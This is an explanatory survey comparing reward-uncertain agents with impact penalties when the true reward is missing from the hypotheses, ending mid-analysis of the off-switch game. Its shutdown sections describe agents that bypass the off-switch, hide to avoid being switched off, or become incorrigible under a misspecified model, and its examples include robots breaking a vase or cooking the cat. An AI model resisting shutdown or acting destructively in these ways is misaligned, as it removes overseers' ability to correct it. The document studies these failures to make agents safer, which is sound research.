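# Cautious AI agents when the true reward is missing from their hypotheses: reward uncertainty compared with side-effect penalties

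## Two ways to make an agent cautious

Reward uncertainty and side-effect penalties are two ways to make an AI agent act cautiously when its designers may have described its goal badly. Both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent tries to find the actions that collect the most reward. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each action in each situation. Ordinarily, the agent treats the function its designers wrote as a complete description of what matters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model of AI and argues that it fails outside the laboratory because people can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly.

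The field's stock example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A designer rewards a robot for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. A vase of water stands on the shortest path, and the robot knocks it over. Because the reward function leaves out the vase, it favors breaking the vase for any gain in speed, however small. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would have to think of it first, and the same is true of damage to the room's walls and electrical sockets. In Russell's grimmer version, which appears in Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*, a domestic robot with hungry children to feed and an empty fridge cooks the family cat, because its objective covers nutritional value but not sentimental value.

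Suppose the vase belongs to a family. The *true reward* is the function that scores outcomes as the family would. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no such function exists if some human values cannot be measured on a common scale, but the models below all assume that there is one. Amodei and colleagues listed two remedies for a designer who cannot write down the true reward. The designer can keep the agent uncertain about the reward or penalize it for changing its surroundings.

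### Leaving the agent uncertain

A *reward-uncertain agent* keeps a probability distribution over many reward functions. The functions it gives nonzero probability make up its *hypothesis space*. Its *prior* is the distribution it starts with, and its *posterior* is the distribution after it updates on evidence, which here means human behaviour. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell states the idea in three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

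To learn from behaviour, the agent needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the *noisily rational human*, who picks better options more often but not always. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, write it as

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,a;\theta)/\beta\big)$$

Here θ is one candidate reward function, and Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards, if θ is correct. The number β sets how noisy the person's choices are. The person always picks the best option when β is near zero and picks at random when β is very large.

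For example, suppose the robot initially gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the family cares only about speed or that it also wants to keep the rug clean. The robot then sees someone carry a box the long way round the rug. The long route is worth 1 under both hypotheses, while the short route is worth 2 under the speed hypothesis and 0 under the rug hypothesis. With β = 1, the formula gives the long route a probability of 27% under the speed hypothesis and 73% under the rug hypothesis. The robot therefore raises its probability for the rug hypothesis from 50% to 73%.

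The standard setting for such an agent is the *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot with identical payoffs. The game begins by drawing a starting state and a reward parameter θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players observe the state, act, and receive the same reward, which is computed with θ. Because the robot's reward depends on a parameter it cannot see, the robot has an incentive to learn about θ and the human has an incentive to teach it, without anyone programming either incentive separately. Some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot does not need to store the whole history.

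The paper analyzes a small game in which the human makes two items, the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a paperclip, and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. If the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ and assumes that the human will make two staples whenever θ is below one third, then after seeing two staples its posterior is uniform between 0 and one third. It acts as if θ were the average, one sixth. Ninety staples are then worth 75 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

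No value of θ in this game describes a person who already has enough office supplies. That is harmless inside the game, because the game draws the person's θ from the same distribution that the robot uses as its prior, so the true reward is never missing. Outside the game, a designer has to write the list of hypotheses and may leave out the true reward. A hypothesis space without the true reward is called *misspecified*.

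Newer work considers many more possible rewards but still assumes that the true one is among them. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a Minecraft-like building game with more than 10^400 possible goals, where earlier studies had fewer than 20. When it helped a simulated human build houses it had not seen in training, the assistant placed about 27% of the goal structure and cut the human's building actions from roughly 200 to 158. But every goal is an arrangement of blocks in a grid, so none of them can represent a player's preference about the order in which the rooms are built. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a theoretical paper, also assumes that the human has one of N possible preferences and that the reward function depends on which one.

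Uncertainty can also make an agent *defer*, that is, let a human order, correction or shutdown instruction take effect. Suppose the robot gives 80% probability to its plan being worth 10 to the family and 20% to its being worth −30. If the robot announces the plan and waits, a family member who knows what the plan is worth will allow it in the good cases and stop it in the bad ones. Waiting is therefore worth 8 on average, compared with 2 for acting at once and 0 for doing nothing. Because the family member knows something the robot doesn't, and the robot's score is the family's score, the robot does better by leaving the veto in place. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved a general version in *The Off-Switch Game*. They traced the incentive to the agent's uncertainty about what the person prefers and the person's effectiveness at choosing what they prefer.

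Most of this method's failures start from the 20%. If the plan does no harm under any of the robot's hypotheses, the robot expects a reward of 10 whether or not it asks. If it also thinks the person might press the button by mistake, it expects a lower reward from asking.

### Charging the agent for change

The other method leaves the designer's reward function in place and subtracts a charge, the *impact penalty*. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a form that covers most proposals. With the baseline written for short as b_t, it reads

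$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

R_spec is the specified reward, which concerns the box. The *baseline* b_t is the state the world would be in at time t under some default, usually the agent doing nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state s_t has moved from that baseline, and the *penalty coefficient* λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily that movement counts. The penalty assumes that people have already arranged their homes to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good. It can therefore protect the vase even if the designer never thought of it.

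The penalty requires choosing a baseline and a measure d. If the baseline is the room's initial state, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. Amodei and colleagues point out that such an agent would resist those changes, including other people's actions. A baseline of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids this problem. The measure d is harder to choose. Counting altered objects or pixels, for example, will not distinguish a broken vase from a slightly displaced cushion.

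*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures change by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of *auxiliary goals*, extra reward functions R_1 to R_n that serve only as measuring instruments. The reward it maximises is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

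R(s, a) is the specified reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Q_{R_i}(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal from then on. The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing at this step. The denominator is the sum of Q_{R_i}(s, ∅) over all the auxiliary goals, and dividing by it keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. This version requires those rewards to be non-negative.

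The absolute value in the numerator penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. Penalizing gains matters because an agent about to be switched off could hide to keep all its auxiliary goals within reach, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding.

In the living-room example, suppose there are two auxiliary goals, one that needs the vase intact and one that only needs the robot to reach the door. Each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Smashing the vase reduces the vase goal to 0 and leaves the door goal unchanged, so the fraction is 10/20, or one half. If the shortcut earns 0.2 more specified reward than a detour that affects neither goal, the robot takes the detour when λ is 0.6, because the penalty is 0.3, but takes the shortcut when λ is 0.2, because the penalty is only 0.1. If neither auxiliary goal depended on the vase, the penalty for smashing it would be zero for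 any λ, and the robot would take the shortcut.

Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the specified reward might be. They do not assume that the true reward is among the auxiliary goals, and in their small grid worlds, randomly generated goals were often enough. For a designer who expects to forget things, the method's main attraction is that nobody needs to have listed the true reward.

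In an early comparison, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), the two methods failed on different tasks. In one task, a vase stood on the robot's path but far from any route that Alice, the simulated human, would reasonably take. A robot that followed only the specified reward broke the vase, while two robots with impact penalties went round it. A robot that inferred Alice's preferences from the state of the room also broke it. Its hypotheses included a feature for broken vases, but it inferred a weight near zero for that feature because Alice had no reason to go near the vase. In another task, a toy train would run out of power unless the robot brought it a battery. The inferring robot did so, but the penalised robots counted moving the battery as a side effect and let the train stop.

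The two methods are closely related, however. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives something like an impact penalty from an assistance game in which the human reveals the true reward all at once, with a fixed probability p at each step, and the agent learns nothing before that. Until then, the best policy maximises the average reward over the prior minus p/(1 − p) times the expected loss, relative to a default policy, of the agent's ability to pursue whatever reward the human may reveal. The factor p/(1 − p) acts like λ and increases with p, so the agent gives more weight to keeping its options open when a correction is likely to come sooner. The derivation assumes that the correction arrives however the agent behaves, and that the agent accepts it.

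### Three ways to be wrong about the reward

A reward-uncertain agent can go wrong through its prior, its hypothesis space or its model of the human, and these errors have different cures.

If the true reward merely has a low prior, evidence can usually correct the mistake. Suppose the robot in the rug example initially gives the rug hypothesis a probability of only 10%, but the hypothesis is true. The probability rises to 23% after one trip the long way round, 45% after two and 69% after three. This correction depends on the person having an action that distinguishes the hypotheses and enough time to take it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a block-building game with two possible goals in which the human's best opening move is the same for both. If the robot initially gives the wrong goal a probability of more than two thirds, the human cannot stop it from building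 the wrong structure.

If the true reward is missing from the agent's hypotheses, more evidence does not help, because updating multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood and zero stays zero. The most common cause is a *missing feature*, something people care about that no hypothesis includes. Suppose the family walks round the rug because the vase stands on it, but none of the robot's hypotheses includes the vase. Starting from even odds, the robot is 95% confident after three trips that the family is protecting the rug. If someone then takes the rug to the cleaner's and puts the vase back on the bare floor, the robot will take the direct path with its next box and hit the vase. A programming error can also exclude the true reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which one wrong sign in the reward formula is enough.

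The agent can also have the right hypotheses and misread the person. It may set β too low and treat a slip as a considered choice, or it may be wrong about what the person is trying to do. In the office-supplies game, a person who maximises the value of her own two items makes one of each only when θ is exactly one half. A person who is trying to teach the robot makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, because the clearer signal outweighs the small loss of value. A robot that expects the first kind of person but observes the second making one of each will conclude that θ is exactly one half, when it could be anywhere in that range.

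AUP uses no posterior over rewards and no model of a human, so these errors cannot arise in the same form. But its designer can choose the wrong λ, the wrong baseline, or auxiliary goals that do not depend on anything people value. Comparing the methods therefore requires a common standard for judging the consequences of different mistakes.

### Graceful degradation

A method *degrades gracefully* if it passes three separate tests: its loss grows in proportion to the designer's error, the error is noticeable, and people can still correct the agent.

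Loss here is the difference between the true reward the agent would have earned without the designer's mistake and the true reward it actually earns, both as scored by the family. A minor omission should cause only a minor loss. A method fails this test if a small omission, or a small change in one setting, can produce an arbitrarily large loss.

The error shows only if someone can notice it before the damage is done. It might appear in the agent's behaviour or in its calculations, for instance when people keep giving orders that none of its hypotheses can explain.

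Correction has to work despite the error that made it necessary. Carey notes that a shutdown button is there in case every other assurance has failed. If the agent obeys it only when its prior and reward model are sound, the button is unreliable when either is wrong, which is when the family most needs it.

A method can pass one test and fail another. A robot whose λ is far too high may never leave its charger, which makes it useless, but anyone can see the fault and turn λ down. The fault in the robot that has settled on the rug is harder to see, because that robot behaves perfectly until the rug is sent out for cleaning.

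## How Bayesian updating behaves when every hypothesis is false

The robot that became 95% sure about the rug after three trips applied Bayes' rule correctly. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divides each result by their total so that the new probabilities add up to one. This division removes any information about how poorly the hypotheses predicted the evidence as a group. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal probability. If an observation has probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, their posterior probabilities are 90% and 10%. They would be the same if the likelihoods were 0.009 and 0.001, even though the observation would then be very surprising under both hypotheses. The posterior ranks hypotheses against each other, and no step in the calculation tests whether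 any of them is true. The rule fails only when the evidence has probability exactly zero under every hypothesis, because it then requires dividing by zero.

### Why the closest hypothesis wins

Suppose the robot delivers boxes, and before each delivery a member of the family orders it to put the box in the hall or in the study. She has no preference between the rooms and names the hall half the time, independently of her other orders. The robot has two hypotheses, both false. One is that she slightly prefers the hall and will name it in 60% of her orders, and the other is that she strongly prefers it and will name it in 80%.

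Each hall order multiplies the odds on the 60% hypothesis by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and each study order multiplies them by 0.4/0.2, or 2. One order of each kind multiplies the odds by 1.5, which adds about 0.41 to their natural logarithm, or 0.20 per order. After 50 evenly split orders, odds that started at 1 to 1 reach 1.5^25, about 25,000 to 1, so the robot is almost certain that she slightly prefers the hall.

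The general rule needs a measure of how far a hypothesis lies from the process that produces the data. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a hypothesis P from the true distribution P₀ is

$$D(P_0 \,\|\, P) = \sum_x P_0(x) \ln \frac{P_0(x)}{P(x)}$$

For each possible observation x, it compares the true probability with the one the hypothesis gave, and it averages the logarithm of that ratio over data from the real process. It is zero only if the two distributions agree everywhere. Now take n independent observations and two hypotheses, P₁ and P₂. The logarithm of the posterior odds on P₁ is the logarithm of the prior odds plus n terms of the form ln(P₁(x)/P₂(x)). By the law of large numbers, the average of those terms approaches

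$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\ln \frac{P_1(x)}{P_2(x)}\right] = D(P_0 \,\|\, P_2) - D(P_0 \,\|\, P_1)$$

If P₁ has the smaller divergence, the right-hand side is positive, so the log odds on P₁ grow in proportion to n and the odds grow exponentially. In the example, the divergences are 0.020 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.223 for the 80% hypothesis, and their difference is the 0.20 per order. The prior odds enter once, as a constant, so a prior that gives both hypotheses some probability can delay this outcome but not prevent it.

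Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied this limit without assuming that any hypothesis is true. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set of hypotheses that Berk called the *asymptotic carrier*. The set depends on the hypothesis space, the prior and the process that produces the data, and it can hold more than one hypothesis. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, added conditions under which the posterior shrinks to a single point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to much richer hypothesis spaces, such as the set of all curves that might fit some data. They proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior gathers around the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, at a speed that depends on how much prior probability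 lies near it and how complex the hypothesis space is. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, gave examples in which the posterior fails to gather around the closest hypothesis even though the prior puts some probability near it.

When the model is wrong, the posterior's width also stops matching the real accuracy of the estimate, as the review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) explains. If the hypothesis space contains the truth, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that, with enough data, the posterior of a regular model approaches a bell curve with the right width. Misspecified models can still produce a bell curve, and *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves new versions of the theorem for a class of them. But because the width is wrong, a robot that reports 99% confidence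 may be right much less than 99% of the time, even about which of its hypotheses is closest to the truth.

Bayesian updating can reach a correct conclusion even when every hypothesis is false. In one of Kleijn and van der Vaart's examples, a statistician fits a curve to noisy data and wrongly assumes that the noise is normally distributed. The posterior still converges to the right curve, because the mistake concerns only the noise. Whether a robot would also reach the right conclusion depends on which part of its model is wrong.

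### Confidence without a winner

The robot could instead have two different hypotheses about the boxes. Under one, the family member prefers the study and will name the hall in 30% of her orders; under the other, she prefers the hall and will name it in 70%. She still names each room half the time, so the hypotheses are equally wrong. Each hall order multiplies the odds on the 70% hypothesis by 7/3, and each study order divides them by 7/3.

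The log odds therefore take a random walk, with steps of 0.85 up or down and no overall direction, and their possible values spread out as orders accumulate. One hypothesis has a probability above 99% whenever one room is at least six orders ahead of the other. The chance of such a lead is about 62% after 100 orders and about 87% after 1,000. The robot is usually very confident, but chance determines which room it favours, and over a long enough period it will change its mind again and again.

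Berk warned of this behaviour in 1966, with an example in which the posterior never settles on any fixed distribution over the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart describe a similar tie, in which the data have a true mean of 0 and the hypothesis space leaves out every mean between −1 and 1. They call the situation somewhat artificial, which is fair for the large hypothesis spaces that interest them. A designer who writes a short list of candidate rewards could produce a near-tie much more easily.

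### Close in behaviour, far apart in value

Each hypothesis is a complete reward function, and the data may bear on only a small part of it. A robot that is slightly wrong about which room someone prefers does little harm, but errors in the parts of the reward function that the data don't test could do more.

The 60% and 80% hypotheses might also differ about the vase, with the 80% hypothesis assigning a loss of 100 to breaking it and the 60% hypothesis assigning none. The true reward values the rooms equally and includes the loss of 100, a combination that neither hypothesis has. The robot can take a shortcut that gains 1 but breaks the vase. At even odds, the shortcut's expected value is 1 − 50 = −49, so the robot goes the long way. The robot then starts receiving orders about boxes. After about 23 of them, the probability of the 80% hypothesis typically falls below 1%, the shortcut's expected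 value turns positive, and the robot breaks the vase for a true loss of 99. The robot stopped being careful without any evidence about the vase, because the hypothesis that included the vase was worse at predicting where boxes should go.

Two hypotheses may also differ only in what they predict about situations the robot never encounters. Kleijn and van der Vaart point out that the data cannot separate such hypotheses, so the posterior can't either. The robot's beliefs about those situations therefore come from its prior.

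A better model of human behaviour can make the inferred reward worse. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) constructs a case with two possible rewards, three possible behaviours and nine observations, and compares two models of the person. One matches the observed frequencies exactly and gives the nine behaviours four times the probability that the other does. But when a robot uses the models to infer the reward from behaviour, the better predictor of behaviour gives the nine correct rewards a joint probability of 12.5%, while the other gives them 14.8%. This happens because the prior makes the two rewards equally likely, although one accounts for six of the nine observations, and the worse model's error happens to compensate.

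Milli and Dragan found the same problem in demonstrations from 60 people, who moved through grids of coloured tiles where each colour was either safe or dangerous. Some participants only had to score well, while others knew that a learner would study their route. One simulated robot assumed that people pursue the reward, and another assumed that they try to teach. The robot that assumed teaching inferred the reward no more accurately than the other, even when people were trying to teach. The researchers then gave it a mixture of both assumptions, which predicted those participants far better but did not improve its guesses about the reward.

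### How sensitive reward inference is to a wrong model of the person

Even when the true reward is in the hypothesis space, every prediction can be false if the robot has the wrong model of the person. Suppose the 80% hypothesis in the box example combines the right reward with a wrong model. Its predictions are the same as before, so the robot still ends up giving odds of 25,000 to 1 against the true reward.

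*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors in the human model are harmless when inferring a reward from behaviour with unlimited data. Its stricter test is whether the learned reward ranks all policies, or rules for choosing actions, in the same order as the true reward. If the model assumes a noisily rational human, the only error that passes this test is a wrong noise level β, which just rescales the inferred reward. If the learned reward need only have the same best policies as the true one, the model works for any person who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the model instead assumes that people always act optimally, no error is harmless. With limited data, a wrong β does more harm.

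None of the standard models passed either test when the robot was wrong about the person's discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, in the worst case, even a nearly correct discount factor does not give a nearly correct reward, as Skalse and Abate had earlier presumed it would. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, for some true reward the learned reward is at least 0.5 away, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated. Small errors about how actions change the world have the same effect.

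A small error in the discount factor can have a large effect. Suppose a reward function gives 990 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is worth 990 at the moment of entering, so the two cancel and don't affect behaviour. With a factor of 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, so each visit has a net value of 10. Making both amounts a thousand times larger would raise that to 10,000, but they would still cancel at 0.99, so behaviour alone sets no limit on their size. A designer could exclude such rewards from the hypothesis space, but Skalse and Abate note that the true reward would still have to be inside it.

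Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper also shows that small changes in the observed behaviour can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward under every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. With β = 1, a person who names the hall 51% of the time prefers it by 0.04, and a person who names it 49% of the time prefers the study by 0.04. These preferences are opposite, and the paper's scale counts them as such because it ignores the size of a reward. But for someone who only wants boxes delivered, a loss of 0.04 per box is not a disaster. The theorem limits what behaviour can guarantee about the reward, but it is less informative about how much a typical robot would lose.

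Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, despite first proving a negative result. They considered tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, and a learner that picks the reward under which the observed actions are most probable. They showed that, for any data and any model of the person, there could be a person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible value. Such a person is very unlikely to occur in practice, because their behaviour must differ from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

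Their positive theorem excludes such people by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters θ, with curvature at least c. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

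Here θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, π* is the person's real behaviour, and π̃ is the robot's model of it. The average on the right is over the situations s that the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound, but the bound is loose when behaviour changes little with the reward. For a noisily rational choice between two options whose values differ by θ, with β = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of the chosen option. If θ can be large enough for the person to pick one option 99% of the time, c is about 0.01, and the squared error can be about 200 times the divergence.

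In experiments, the errors stayed moderate. Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing a grid with lava, who could stop early for a small reward or go on to a goal of unknown value. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others gave too little weight to the future. In a second task, a robot had to infer the position of a landing pad in the game Lunar Lander. The researchers recorded ten people playing, many of whom crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. As they moved the robot's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this human policy, the error in the inferred position shrank, and no small modelling error produced a terrible reward.

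Both sets of results can be right, because Skalse and Abate look for the worst of all possible rewards, while Hong and colleagues tested a single unknown number in each task and always included its true value in the range. Skalse and Abate also object that the distance between parameters is a poor guide to whether two rewards lead to the same actions, and that nobody has established how often the concavity condition holds. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when the condition fails could lead to a catastrophically bad inference without the user knowing it. Neither theory covers the case where the hypotheses leave out a feature of the true reward.

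A robot's errors in modelling people can matter more than people's irrationality. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that knew the bias with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the differences between biases. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a much larger one further off. A robot that assumes she can see both concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the larger one.

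### Wrong guesses about what the person could have done

To interpret a choice, a robot also needs to know what the alternatives were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its bright packaging. A robot that believes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

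The researchers simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava and a goal. They kept the true reward among the robot's hypotheses but gave the robot a wrong set of alternatives. Regret is how much less true reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the correct set, so negative regret means the robot did better with the wrong set.

| Who could choose the best option | The robot's assumed set, compared with the real one | Mean regret |
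|---|---|---|
| The person, and the robot knew it | Too small | 0.04 |
| The person, and the robot knew it | Too large | −0.04 |
| The person, and the robot knew it | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Nobody, but the robot thought the person could | Too large | 0.23 |
| Nobody, but the robot thought the person could | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of the errors left the robot's behaviour no worse. Freedman and colleagues also proved that the average regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from the real set and the assumed set, and if swapping the two sets gives an equally likely case. Each harmful error is then matched by an equally likely error that helps by the same amount.

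The last row is very different, with a worst case of 24.7. There, the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot believes she had. If she picks a long path through lava because every path open to her was bad, a robot that imagines shorter and safer alternatives infers that she prefers long paths and lava, which is the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many alternatives when in doubt, because that makes the mildest errors more likely and the worst ones less likely. A realistic bias can still do damage. When they simulated a person who considered only paths that ended at the goal, the robot lost 0.67 because it thought she had rejected a path that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere.

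### When the agent's actions decide what it learns

So far the evidence has not depended on what the robot did, but in a home, the robot's behaviour affects what it sees next. If it never carries boxes past the vase, nobody has a reason to warn it about the vase. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that the actions of an agent that learns this way sometimes never settle.

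*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) works out every possible outcome for an agent with two actions and two hypotheses. The agent uses *Thompson sampling*. At each step, it draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the reward it receives. When the hypotheses recommend different actions, there are three regimes.

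Suppose a robot cooks either soup or curry, and the family rates every dinner. Soup's true average rating is 1 and curry's is 2, both with variance 1. The robot's soup hypothesis predicts averages of 1.2 for soup and 0 for curry, while its curry hypothesis predicts 0 for soup and 1.8 for curry. Soup ratings average closer to 1.2 than to 0, so soup dinners tend to support the soup hypothesis, and curry dinners support the curry hypothesis in the same way. Dai and colleagues call this regime *self-confirming*. The robot eventually settles on one dish, and early luck can make it the wrong one. If it settles on soup, the family loses an average of one point per dinner indefinitely, and the ratings give the robot little reason to switch.

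Now suppose that each hypothesis overrates the dish it recommends. The soup hypothesis predicts 3 for soup and 2 for curry, and the curry hypothesis predicts 1 for soup and 3 for curry. In this *self-defeating* regime, soup dinners shift the log odds toward the curry hypothesis by 2 on average, and curry dinners shift them back by 0.5. The posterior therefore never converges, and in the long run the robot cooks soup about a fifth of the time. The family keeps losing here too, but someone can at least notice the problem because the menu keeps changing.

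In the remaining regime, one hypothesis is closer to the truth whichever action the agent takes, and the posterior converges to it as long as both hypotheses start with some probability. This does no lasting harm if that hypothesis leads the agent to the right action. Dai and colleagues find the same three patterns under other decision rules based on a posterior. They also find that, under mild symmetry conditions, it becomes harder for all the hypotheses to survive as their number grows. An agent with a longer list of false hypotheses is therefore more likely to become confident in one or a few of them than to remain in doubt.

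### Remedies and their limits

*Tempering* makes the posterior change more slowly. The agent raises each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior, so each observation counts as only a fraction of one. With η = 0.1, the 50 orders that produced odds of 25,000 to 1 produce odds of less than 3 to 1, and the vase is safe for about 230 orders instead of 23. But tempering shrinks all the log odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change which hypothesis is closest. After 500 orders, the odds are back at 25,000 to 1. With the equally wrong 30% and 70% hypotheses, after 10,000 orders one of them again has over 99% of the posterior about 58% of the time.

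A designer could reduce η as the data accumulate, so that all the orders together never carry more weight than ten orders. The odds on the 60% hypothesis would then stay below 8 to 1. This would keep the robot in doubt permanently, but a robot with a true hypothesis could never become sure of it either.

A *model check* compares the data with what the leading hypothesis predicted, instead of comparing hypotheses with each other. This works well on the equally wrong pair. If the robot favours the 70% hypothesis after 100 orders, it should have seen about 70 hall orders, give or take 4.6, so a count near 50 is strong evidence of an error. The check is much weaker against the 60% hypothesis. After 50 orders, the robot should have seen 30 hall orders, give or take 3.5, so the actual count of 25 is not very surprising. The gap takes about 96 orders on average to reach two standard deviations,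 and by then the robot in the vase example has long been taking the shortcut. A check can detect only errors that show in behaviour, and the harmful part of a hypothesis may hardly show there.

Freedman and colleagues describe the clearest sign that the robot's model is wrong, a human choice that the robot thought impossible. They recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default behaviour, which a designer would have to specify in advance. A noisily rational model gives some probability to every action it includes, so none of those actions can produce this sign, and the robot can always attribute a strange choice among them to noise. A weaker sign is that no hypothesis explains a person's orders or physical corrections well, in which case the robot can lower its confidence.

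The designer can also enlarge the hypothesis space. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) proves strong guarantees for a Bayesian agent exploring an unfamiliar environment, provided its prior belongs to a sufficiently expressive class. That agent observes its rewards directly, so experience can correct its mistakes about them, whereas a reward-uncertain agent sees only human behaviour. A larger space also contains more rewards that fit that behaviour equally well.

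Skalse and Abate recommend inspecting learned rewards before using them and combining behavioural data with other sources of information. They also suggest choosing actions with methods that account for the possibility that the learned reward is wrong, such as impact penalties.

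## Shutdown games with a wrong reward model

A family can still switch off a robot that has inferred the wrong reward, provided the robot does not interfere with the switch. A reward-uncertain agent decides whether to interfere by comparing expected rewards, as it does for every other choice. Researchers have studied this decision in a series of small games, most of them simple enough to solve by hand.

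### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the choice as a one-round game. The robot has a plan worth U to the family, and a robot that is off is worth 0. The mother knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, which bypasses the switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also announce the plan and wait, and the mother then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

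Suppose the mother is rational, so that she allows the plan if U is 0 or more and stops it otherwise. Waiting then earns U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average cannot be lower than either average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without her, so waiting is always at least as good. Let B be the plan's expected benefit, E[max(U, 0)], and let H be its expected harm, E[max(−U, 0)]. Acting is worth B − H, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth B, so waiting beats acting by H and beats switching off by B. Both margins are positive as long as the robot thinks the plan could be good and could also be bad.

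The inequality holds for any distribution over U, even a badly wrong one, so a misspecified hypothesis space cannot make waiting look worse than acting to a robot that believes the human is rational. But if the action is harmless under all of the robot's hypotheses, H is zero and the robot has no reason to prefer waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of U finds waiting optimal only if the human is rational.

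The result also depends on the mother's choice carrying information about U. If the robot assumes the switch is triggered at random, waiting yields only a fraction of E[U], and the robot would do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off.

### When the human makes mistakes

People misjudge plans and press buttons by accident. The simplest way to allow for this is to have the mother make the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever is at stake. Good plans then go ahead with probability 1 − ε and bad plans with probability ε, so waiting is worth (1 − ε)B − εH. Acting is still worth B − H. Subtracting one from the other shows that the robot prefers waiting to acting only if

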